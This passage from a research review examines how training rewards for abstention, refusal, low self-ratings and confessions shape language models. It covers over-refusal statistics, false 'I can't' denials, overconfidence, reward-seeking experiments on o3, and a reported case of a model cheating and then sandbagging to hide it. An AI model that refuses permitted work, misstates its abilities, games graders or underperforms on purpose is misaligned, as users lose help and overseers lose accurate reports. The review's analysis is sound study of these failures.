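The adaptive credit has two parts. For each question, the researchers first estimate p, the chance of a right answer, using a version of the model trained without abstention. They then set the base credit to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the base credit is 1 − p, and abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever p is below 50%. When γ is 0.2, the value used for the adaptive results in the table, a question with a 30% chance of a right answer has a base credit of only 0.21, and abstaining has the higher expected reward only when p is below about 25%.

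The second part lowers the credit when the model abstains more often than expected on a batch of questions. The credit approaches −1 as abstentions approach 100%. Since a wrong answer earns 0, even guessing earns more than abstaining once the credit is negative. This removes the first condition for collapse, because always abstaining no longer earns more than answering everything. But the correction has to come early, because if every sample for a question abstains, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, however negative the reward is.

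With the warm start, the adaptive credit reduced wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions and right answers from 55 to 53. With the fixed credit of 0.20, the model lost more right answers and was slightly less accurate when it did answer. The courage factor, γ, matters a good deal. With γ at 1 and the ordinary start, the model got only 32.2% of questions right and abstained on 36.0%.

Che and colleagues also cite the paper on KARL, a 2026 method that ties rewards to the boundary of a model's knowledge, as describing an "abstention trap" in training. So the problem has come up in work on improving abstention as well as in experiments designed to produce it.

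### What hallucination rates leave out

Guessing has been the more common fault in released models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with L at 1. In the original *AA-Omniscience* results, only three models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. By October 2026, the best score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) was 54, even though the new version had dropped questions that were too easy.

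The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully right, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible, and a net score of 0.

Something close to this happened in the older version of the test. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. No model got more than 67% of the questions on that version right, so MiniCPM5-1B must have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of them. The true share is probably much higher for such a small model.

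Two of the published numbers are enough to work out the rest. The table shows this for two leading models in the October results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, but it also gave about 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

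Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in October, at 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score. Its net score was therefore at most about 46, so it got at most about half of the questions right and declined or only partly answered about half or more. It may have known less than Carbon and judged its limits well, or it may have declined questions it could have answered.

Changes in hallucination rate between models are easier to interpret when accuracy is reported too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was slightly higher. The newer model was more willing to abstain, but it didn't give fewer right answers overall.

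Even with all of these numbers, we can't tell whether a model is declining questions it knows the answers to. The invented models below each face 100 questions. The last column shows how many declined questions each model would get right if it had to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering | Net score | Right if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
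| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 64% | 28 | – |
| Declines what it doesn't know | 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 94% | 56 | 4 of 36 |
| Declines much of what it knows | 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 94% | 56 | 27 of 36 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | – | 0 | 64 of 100 |

Accuracy and coverage are enough to identify the model that never answers. The two models in the middle have identical results, so telling them apart requires making them answer the questions they declined, as Che and colleagues did with Qwen. The first would get 4 right and 32 wrong, so it was right to decline. The second would get 27 right and 9 wrong, raising its net score from 56 to 74.

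## What models say about their own abilities: refusals, self-ratings and confessions

A model may also refuse a request it could handle because the request looks dangerous. Safety training rewards models for refusing harmful requests, which can lead them to refuse harmless requests that look similar. Some refusals include a false claim about ability, such as "I can't draw". Developers also ask models to rate their own work and report their own faults, and rewarding low ratings or frequent admissions of fault could make those reports less accurate. In most measurements, however, current models still overrate their chances of success and the quality of their work.

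### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but asks how to stop a computer program. Training a model to refuse toxic requests more often may also make it refuse many harmless requests like this one.

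One likely reason models refuse harmless questions is that harmful requests consist mostly of ordinary words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts. The remaining wording, which the paper calls a refusal trigger, is harmless, but the model has seen it followed by a refusal. In the models' internal activations, the harmless questions they refused were closer to these triggers than the ones they answered. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points to the stock refusal sentence that safety datasets often put before the explanation. A model that repeatedly sees this sentence after certain wording may learn to refuse because of the wording, whatever the request is for.

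Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, with helpful answers, doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They measured how much a model prefers to refuse a given look-alike:

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer).

Let H be the change to the model's parameters that the harmful prompts call for, R the change that would teach it to refuse the look-alike, and A the change that would teach it to answer. After a small training step of size η on the harmful prompts, m changes by about

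η(R·H − A·H),

where the dot product measures how far two changes point in the same direction. Training on harmful prompts therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike whenever H overlaps more with R than with A. Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama-2. The changes from different harmful prompts also resembled one another, so they added up, while those from look-alikes were more scattered. Correct answers to look-alikes push the other way, but they may not push hard enough.

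Chen and colleagues removed the part of the harmless look-alikes' training signal that lay along the main refusal directions, because reducing the influence of the harmful prompts could make the model less safe. They also trained the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. The combined method did up to 14% better on over-refusal than the next-best method, with no loss of safety.

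Their analysis covers training on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the balance of rewards matters too. Suppose refusing a harmful request earns 1, answering a harmless one earns u, and a mistake of either kind earns 0. If the chance that a request is harmful is h, refusing earns h on average and answering earns u(1 − h), so the model should refuse when

h > u/(1 + u).

When u is 1, the model should refuse requests that are more likely harmful than not. When u is 0.25, it should refuse any request with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. When u is 0, it loses nothing by refusing everything.

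*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for answering harmless prompts. The reward averages the scores of a reward model that favors helpful answers and a GPT-5-mini judge that discourages refusals. The judge's instructions include a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that shuts down the conversation), with hedging at 2. A reward based on this scale would discourage hedges as well as refusals, perhaps including those hedges that reflect real doubt.

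### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic reports that its own models very rarely refuse harmless requests. Its 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives refusal rates on harmless test requests of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Opus 4. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers requests in 16 sensitive policy areas and seven languages. The table shows the results for the models alone and for the Claude app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

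| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, app | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

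In all four models, the app made unsafe responses rarer and refusals of harmless requests more common, so extra caution can spread to harmless requests even without further training. The increase in refusals looks small for Fable 5.1, from none to about 1 in 300 harmless requests, while unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47% of harmful requests. The trade-off also appeared between model versions. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

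A low over-refusal rate may also mean that the test has become easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests, so a low rate there is weak evidence about harder requests. Jordan then tried the refused prompts four more times, leaving out the harmful set. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these prompts on some attempts but not others. Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed, and separately recorded requests blocked by a provider's filter, which the model itself might have answered.

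Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of them. Refusals in these models seem to depend more on the kind of help requested than on the topic. The rewriting also changed some of the wording, but alarming words alone can't explain this pattern.

### When "I won't" becomes "I can't"

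A model can refuse a request without making any claim about its ability. If it is able to draw a bomb but declines to, it can honestly reply "I won't draw that." Replying "I can't draw" would be false and could mislead someone who wants to know what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) documents this behavior in Claude 3 Sonnet. The prompt told the model to set morality aside and asked whether it was "physically" able to draw a particular thing in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters), adding that it didn't have to draw anything. Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat and then drew one. Asked about a bomb, it said it couldn't create ASCII art at all. It also claimed it could draw two friends or a mango, but not death, tear gas or a person bullying someone. In about three quarters of the pairs tested, it said it could draw the pleasant item but not the unpleasant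 one, and the reverse never happened.

Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when asked to search the code-sharing site GitHub. It had no internet access, but for "delicious fish" it listed repositories as if it had searched. For "rotten fish" it said, in this case correctly, that it couldn't search. Anthropic describes the model as interpreting "search" narrowly for subjects it tends to avoid.

The third example is a single anecdote about an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Other copies of the model had been browsing Wikipedia and doing similar tasks for hours. When a researcher asked a new copy to find photos of them online, it said it had no internet access. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, and the model clicked on the text editor next to Firefox instead.

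Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often Claude models behave this way, or why. The post doesn't give the number of pairs behind the three-quarters figure, and according to the post, the word "physically" may have made the model unsure of its abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't deny being able to draw ASCII art. The examples show that false denials can happen, but they all come from old models.

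Refusal training offers one possible explanation, although Anthropic didn't test it. If a judge only checks whether the model declined, "I can't" gets the same reward as "I won't", so training doesn't favor the true one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a scale with a single level for a clear "can't/won't" refusal. That does no harm in training on harmless prompts, where the judge discourages both. But if a developer used the same scale to reward refusals of harmful requests, a false claim of inability would get full credit. A judge could avoid this by giving less credit when the model denies an ability it is known to have. A false denial can also serve a purpose for the model, but these examples don't establish one.

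### Forecasts of success are mostly too high

Models rarely underrate themselves when they predict whether they will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

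The researchers also offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. Even after seeing the results of its earlier contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, roughly the ideal share, but its stated chances of success fell much less and stayed too high. A model's stated view of its ability can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act.

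Working on a task didn't reliably correct the models' forecasts. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

More recent results also show overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Tmax-9B overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of success but failed all 32 attempts.

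### Ratings of finished work depend on the comparison

A model's self-rating can look modest because other judges score the model generously. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain what makes a type of merchant a low or high risk for a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations out of 10, including its own, ten times with the source models named and ten times with their names hidden. A panel of 26 payment experts scored the same explanations.

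| Model | Own score | Compared with the other models' average | Same comparison, authors hidden | Compared with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated themselves lower than the other models did. But GPT-5.1's rating almost exactly matched the experts', and Claude's was slightly higher than theirs. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts', so a model with stricter standards seemed to underrate itself. A developer who raised GPT-5.1's self-rating to match the other models' would have made it less accurate. The evidence covers only one task and one set of explanations per model. Scoring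 the same text ten times shows how consistently a model rates that text, but not how it would rate its other work.

Models' ratings also depend on how the question describes the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200, then score their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The judges saw no prose, so they couldn't recognize their own writing style. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These differences largely reflected how good the selections were. The researchers found no general preference for a model's own work after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything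 the same scores.

Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labeled "another language model" averaged about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. This fits the earlier finding of Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own reply. The wording of a request can therefore change a model's self-rating even when the work stays the same.

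The clearest report of a recent model underrating its work is the forum post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. The researchers had coding agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code, then compared the agents' self-scores with hidden test results. Claude Opus 5 rated itself 11 to 15 points too low, while GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself 7 points too high. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overrated themselves by about 20%.

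But the researchers changed the question between the older and newer models. In the task prompt, they told the older ones to print a score "estimated from your own sense of effort". They asked the newer ones "How well did you do?" in a separate message after they finished, which may suggest to a model that something went wrong. The researchers didn't ask either group what share of hidden tests the program would pass, so a model could give itself 86 because the code was untidy, even if it expected to pass nearly every test.

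Opus 5 also had little room to overrate itself, because its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average. With those results, a model that gave itself 84 every time would seem to underrate itself by about 13 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed 82%, and adding its 7-point overestimate gives an average self-score of about 89. If these averages cover the same runs, the two models gave themselves fairly similar scores, and much of the difference comes from their results. On one program that failed badly, both models gave themselves around 70, but the actual results were 7% and 14.5%. The post doesn't give the number of runs scored, so it is weak evidence that Opus 5 is generally modest.

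Another recent Claude model, Claude Mythos 5.1, shows the opposite fault. Anthropic reports from internal use that it often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. This judgment is qualitative and includes no rate, but it concerns everyday research work rather than a score the model gives when asked.

### What a reward for lower self-ratings would do

None of these studies trained a model to give itself lower ratings, so the effect of such a reward has to come from its formula. Suppose a grader gives a piece of work a score t between 0 and 1, and the model gives itself a rating s on the same scale. The simplest reward is

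wt + b(1 − s),

where w is the weight on good work and b is the size of the bonus for a low rating. The best rating is 0 for any positive bonus, however good the work is.

Training would probably change the self-rating long before it changed the work. To lower the rating from 90% to 50%, the model only has to write a different number, which earns 0.4b every time. Improving the work may require learning something new. Models already vary their self-ratings a little between attempts, so training could start reinforcing the lower ones immediately. The developer would see the reward rise while the quality of the work stayed the same.

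A penalty for inaccurate ratings would limit the damage. If the reward also includes −(s − t)², the best rating is t − b/2, the same shift that a humility bonus causes in stated confidence. Putting this rating back into the formula gives

(w − b)t + b + b²/4

when t is at least b/2. As with stated confidence, the bonus weakens the reward for doing better. With w at 1 and b at 0.4, raising the quality of the work by 10 points earns 0.06 instead of 0.10. If b is larger than w, the model earns more by doing worse work and rating it accordingly, much as a model can improve its calibration by answering wrongly on purpose.

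Suvarna and colleagues list training for accurate self-ratings as an open research direction. Such training would mostly lower current models' ratings, because most are too high. Unlike a bonus for low ratings, it would stop lowering them once they were accurate and would raise those that were too low.

### Training models to confess

In confession training, a model learns to report its own faults. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI added this to the normal reinforcement learning of GPT-5-Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model was prompted to write a confession, which reported how well it had complied with its instructions, and an LLM judge scored the confession for accuracy. This score was used to train only the confession, so admitting a fault did not lower the model's reward for the original answer.

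The researchers tested GPT-5-Thinking in situations unlike its training, where models sometimes cheat a grader or make up facts. They counted how often it admitted the specific fault it had committed. In a test of sandbagging, for instance, the model had to report that it had answered problems incorrectly. It already confessed fairly well before the training and slightly better afterward. The researchers attributed the missed confessions to confusion or ambiguity and found no deliberate omissions, either before or after training.

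Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has tested similar methods, doubts that the improvement came from greater honesty. If the model wasn't already hiding its faults, there was little dishonesty to remove. He thinks the model probably learned to write more thorough reports. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method works on a model that does hide its faults.

In the OpenAI team's best counterexample, a model was told how many words to write in each line and learned to trick a weak grader into accepting answers with the wrong number. As the cheating increased, the share of these answers that the model confessed to rose to 100%. But the researchers didn't run the same training without confessions, so it isn't clear how many the model would have admitted anyway. They expected it would have admitted far fewer, while Marks did not expect the rate to fall.

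Marks concludes more broadly that training on honest reports works when the model would otherwise have lied. In his group's experiments, such training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models trained to lie. Results from a related method also support this conclusion. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even under pressure to conceal them. According to Marks, the same training without the deliberate errors had almost no effect, because the model was already reporting honestly.

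He is less convinced that training has yet created a separate channel where a model tells the truth even if it lies elsewhere. His group tried several ways to create one using a specially marked block of text, but none worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking for the block.

### Why a reward for admissions teaches false ones

OpenAI's main measure counts confessions only in cases where the model had misbehaved, so a model that confessed to everything would get a perfect score. The researchers have since said that false confessions also rose slightly on some tests. The training judge tended to favor longer confessions, which may explain the rise because they contain more sentences that another judge could read as an admission.

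A reward for every admission would make this much worse. Let m be the chance that an answer contains a particular fault, given what the model can tell. If the reward is 1 for an accurate report and 0 for an inaccurate one, confessing the fault earns m on average and denying it earns 1 − m, so the model does better by confessing when m is above 50%. A bonus of 0.4 for each admission lowers that threshold to 30%. If the bonus is more than 1, or if only admissions are rewarded, the model does better by confessing every time.

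A judge that can't reliably check confessions has a similar effect. It may be hard to verify that a model didn't cut corners, even if it's easy to verify that a program crashed. Suppose the judge always catches a false denial but accepts half of all false confessions. If m is the chance of a fault, confessing earns m + 0.5(1 − m) on average, which is more than denying earns whenever m is above a third. The judge's leniency works like a bonus for admissions, though the developer may believe the reward is for accuracy.

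Even a modest rise in false confessions can make a model's confessions much less useful, because most answers may have nothing to confess. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a fault, and the model admits 90 of them. If it also confesses falsely on 5% of the other 900 answers, that adds 45 false confessions, and two thirds of all its confessions are true. If the false confession rate rises to 20%, there are 180 false confessions, and only a third of the total are true. The model would still admit 90% of its faults, so a developer who tracked only that number would see no change.

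Rewarding admissions could also give the model a reason to misbehave. If a true admission earns 1, an accurate report of no fault earns 0, and this reward also trains the original answer, the model gains by committing a small fault and admitting it. Using the reward to train only the confession, as Joglekar and colleagues did, removes this direct incentive. Rewarding an accurate "I followed the instructions" as much as an accurate admission also removes it, and gives the model no reason to prefer the humbler report.

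## When modesty becomes strategic

A model that rates its work too low or confesses to faults it doesn't have may expect nothing in return, in which case its modesty isn't strategic. Suppose a model that can answer 90% of a set of questions correctly predicts that it will get 60% right. There are three ways training could have led to this:

- Habit: training rewarded low numbers, and the model now produces them without representing the reward or any other benefit.
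- Pleasing the grader: the model has a picture of whatever scores its answers, believes that this grader likes modesty, and says 60% to get a better score.
- Consequences: the model wants something beyond the score, such as an easier target or fewer restrictions, and expects a low forecast to help it get that.

If the grader rewards low numbers, all three earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which one a model learns. They would lead to different behavior after training, when no grader is present. A habit would probably continue, while a model that was modest to please the grader would no longer have a reason to be.

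Most tested models still overstate their chances of success. The three routes therefore describe what rewarding humility could produce, and nobody has shown that it made a released model strategically modest.

### Habits that spread without a motive

When a reward favors humble wording, that wording spreads directly. A trait can also spread when the reward ignores it, if it tends to appear in the answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the change in its average level over one training step is

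ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability.

Suppose a reward favors careful answers and ignores hedges. Half of a model's answers are careful. Hedges appear in 40% of the careful answers and 20% of the careless ones, so 30% of all answers contain one. If a training step makes every careful answer 10% more likely and every careless one 10% less likely, the share with a hedge becomes

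0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.31.

The covariance is 0.01, which matches the rise of one percentage point. If nothing else changes, the share reaches 40% once all the answers are careful, even if the model has no goal of appearing modest.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, a change the equation closely tracked. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so following suggestions correlated with reward.

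Through the same process, rewarding humble wording could make a model's work worse. If its humble answers also tend to be thin, rewarding the wording will make thin answers more common. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve modesty. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, however, a trait couldn't spread if none of the possible outputs displayed it, whatever the reward.

Models already give thinner answers in some situations without any apparent incentive. In experiments described on an online forum, researchers wrote two versions of each of 494 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench. Both asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was dishonest or dangerous. In one pair, the user noticed that their husband had suddenly begun slurring his words while they were sorting either pledge receipts for a charity drive or fake receipts for donations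 they had been pocketing.

After excluding refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics, the researchers found that models gave the seemingly malicious users less information and scored lower, but the information they gave was no less likely to be correct. Models also cited fewer papers for these users in literature reviews, though less consistently. The researchers found no loss of quality in code, and almost none on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, where giving more information doesn't raise the score.

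The effects were small, and HealthBench is known to favor long answers. The models may have been partly refusing without announcing it, although versions modified not to refuse gave similar results. The models underperformed even though nothing in the prompts gave them an incentive to do so. They also didn't claim to know less, so this isn't modesty. But a user who gets four suggestions instead of six can't tell that the model could have given two more.

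### Pleasing a grader that seems to like modesty

A model can use modesty to please a grader only if it has some idea of what scores its answers, believes that modest answers score well, and acts on that belief when the user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models put what they believe a grader rewards ahead of what the user or developer wants, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

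To change what a model believed, researchers trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whose preference the model follows. If the documents had covered only the grader's preference, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

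On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the models sided more with the grader, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The models' choices between those alternatives changed much less.

The researchers then put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise.

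| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. So the belief that changed its behavior was that the grader rewarded honesty. When it held that belief, it usually left the task unfinished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports.

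Højmark and colleagues checked their method on copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points.

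These results don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Even in o3, the rise was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so it's unclear why the results disagree.

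Variety in the training tasks may help make modesty strategic. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind has about 100 chances to be reinforced, while working out what the grader wants could help in all 10,000. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough.

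Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

None of this work tested modesty, but the coding-style results are probably the best guide to humble wording, because adding a hedge is about as easy for a model as changing its style of quotation marks. A model that seeks reward and believes its grader favors hedges would probably add them. Whether it would also give worse answers is much less certain, since most graders also reward good answers and the model would have to believe that modesty counted for more.

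Reward-seeking could equally make a model overstate its confidence. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confident answers higher. Medical checklists, by contrast, often reward caveats. A model that could tell which kind of grading to expect could sound cautious about a rash and certain about history, largely regardless of how uncertain it was. A developer who rewards humility in some tasks and confidence in others may even encourage this, because a model that always sounded humble or always sounded confident would score poorly on some of them. But if the model believes that the grader compares its stated confidence with the results, it has a reason to state that confidence accurately.

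### Understating for the consequences

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is doing now. By contrast, a model that understates its ability so that it will get easier tests next month must care about what happens after the episode, expect people to act on the understatement, and know enough about its own ability to hide some of it.

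Strategic modesty isn't always easy to distinguish from modesty meant to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a grader's approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification, and their method doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model underperformed strategically, but it did so to hide cheating rather than ability, and there is no sign that humility training was the cause. Other experiments have found that models can hide abilities from evaluators when they have a reason to.

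### When a low forecast pays people

Economists have studied strategic understatement in people for decades. A factory manager, for example, usually knows better than head office how much the factory can produce. If head office bases the production target on the manager's forecast and pays a bonus for beating the target, the manager gains by forecasting too little.

Martin Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) analyzes a bonus that removes this temptation. Head office proposes a starting target, and the manager replies with a forecast. The bonus is then

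β(forecast − starting target) + α(output − forecast)

if output at least matches the forecast. If output falls short, a larger rate, γ, replaces α. The scheme requires α < β < γ, with all three above zero.

Suppose the rates are $1, $2 and $3 per unit, the starting target is 80 units, and the factory can make 100.

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
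| 80 | $0 | +$20 | $20 |
| 100 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 120 | $80 | −$60 | $20 |

The honest forecast earns the most. Each unit left out of the forecast loses $2 and earns back only $1 when output exceeds the forecast. Producing more also earns more, whatever the forecast. By contrast, a bonus for low self-ratings can make doing good work a disadvantage.

When output is uncertain, raising the forecast by one unit gains β − α if output turns out higher and loses γ − β if it turns out lower. The best forecast is the one with a chance of

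(β − α) / (γ − α)

of falling short. With the rates above, this is 50%. If output is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 units, the manager should forecast 100. If γ rises to $5, the acceptable chance of a shortfall drops to 25% and the best forecast to 90. So a scheme designed to get honest forecasts can still produce cautious ones if it punishes shortfalls heavily.

A larger problem appears when one year's forecast becomes the next year's starting target, which economists call the ratchet effect. In the example, an honest manager earns $40 in the first year. The starting target then rises to 100, so the same forecast and output earn nothing in the second and third years. A manager who forecasts 80 and makes 100 earns $20 every year, or $60 in total. If head office also raises the target in response to high output, the manager must make only 80 to keep the target low. The manager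 then loses the bonus but avoids the work of producing another 20 units each year.

Laboratory experiments, mostly with students playing managers or workers, support the basic prediction. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative Budgeting*, found that people who privately knew their own ability set themselves easier targets when they were paid for beating the target than when they were paid for forecasting honestly. Waller's *Slack in Participative Budgeting* (1988) found that a truth-inducing pay scheme reduced understatement among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones.

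However, Evans, Hannan and colleagues found in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001) that participants often gave up some pay to report honestly, or to lie less than they could have.

People also understate their ability for the sake of their reputation. In Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* (2020), someone with good news decides whether to tell an observer who already has other information. Suppose observers expect the professors in a strong department to rate about 75 out of 100, and a doctorate shows only that someone is above 60. If the professors nearest 60 have the most to gain from mentioning their doctorates, observers may take the mention as a sign of a low rating, so staying silent can be better. Consistent with this, Harbaugh and To found that economists at universities with doctoral programs were less likely to use titles such as "Dr." in voicemail greetings and on syllabi.

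Gibson and Sachau (2000) study a more direct form in *Sandbagging as a Self-Presentational Strategy*. They define sandbagging as falsely predicting a poor performance, or pretending to be unable, to lower other people's expectations. Low expectations relieve pressure and make a later success more impressive. The person may still try as hard as possible, so this definition includes strategic modesty that doesn't harm the work.

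### Where the comparison with people fails

The human examples involve people who already want money, leisure or a good reputation, so paying a manager for low forecasts gives the manager a reason to make them. A model may never represent its training reward, and rewarding it for low forecasts may simply train it to produce them.

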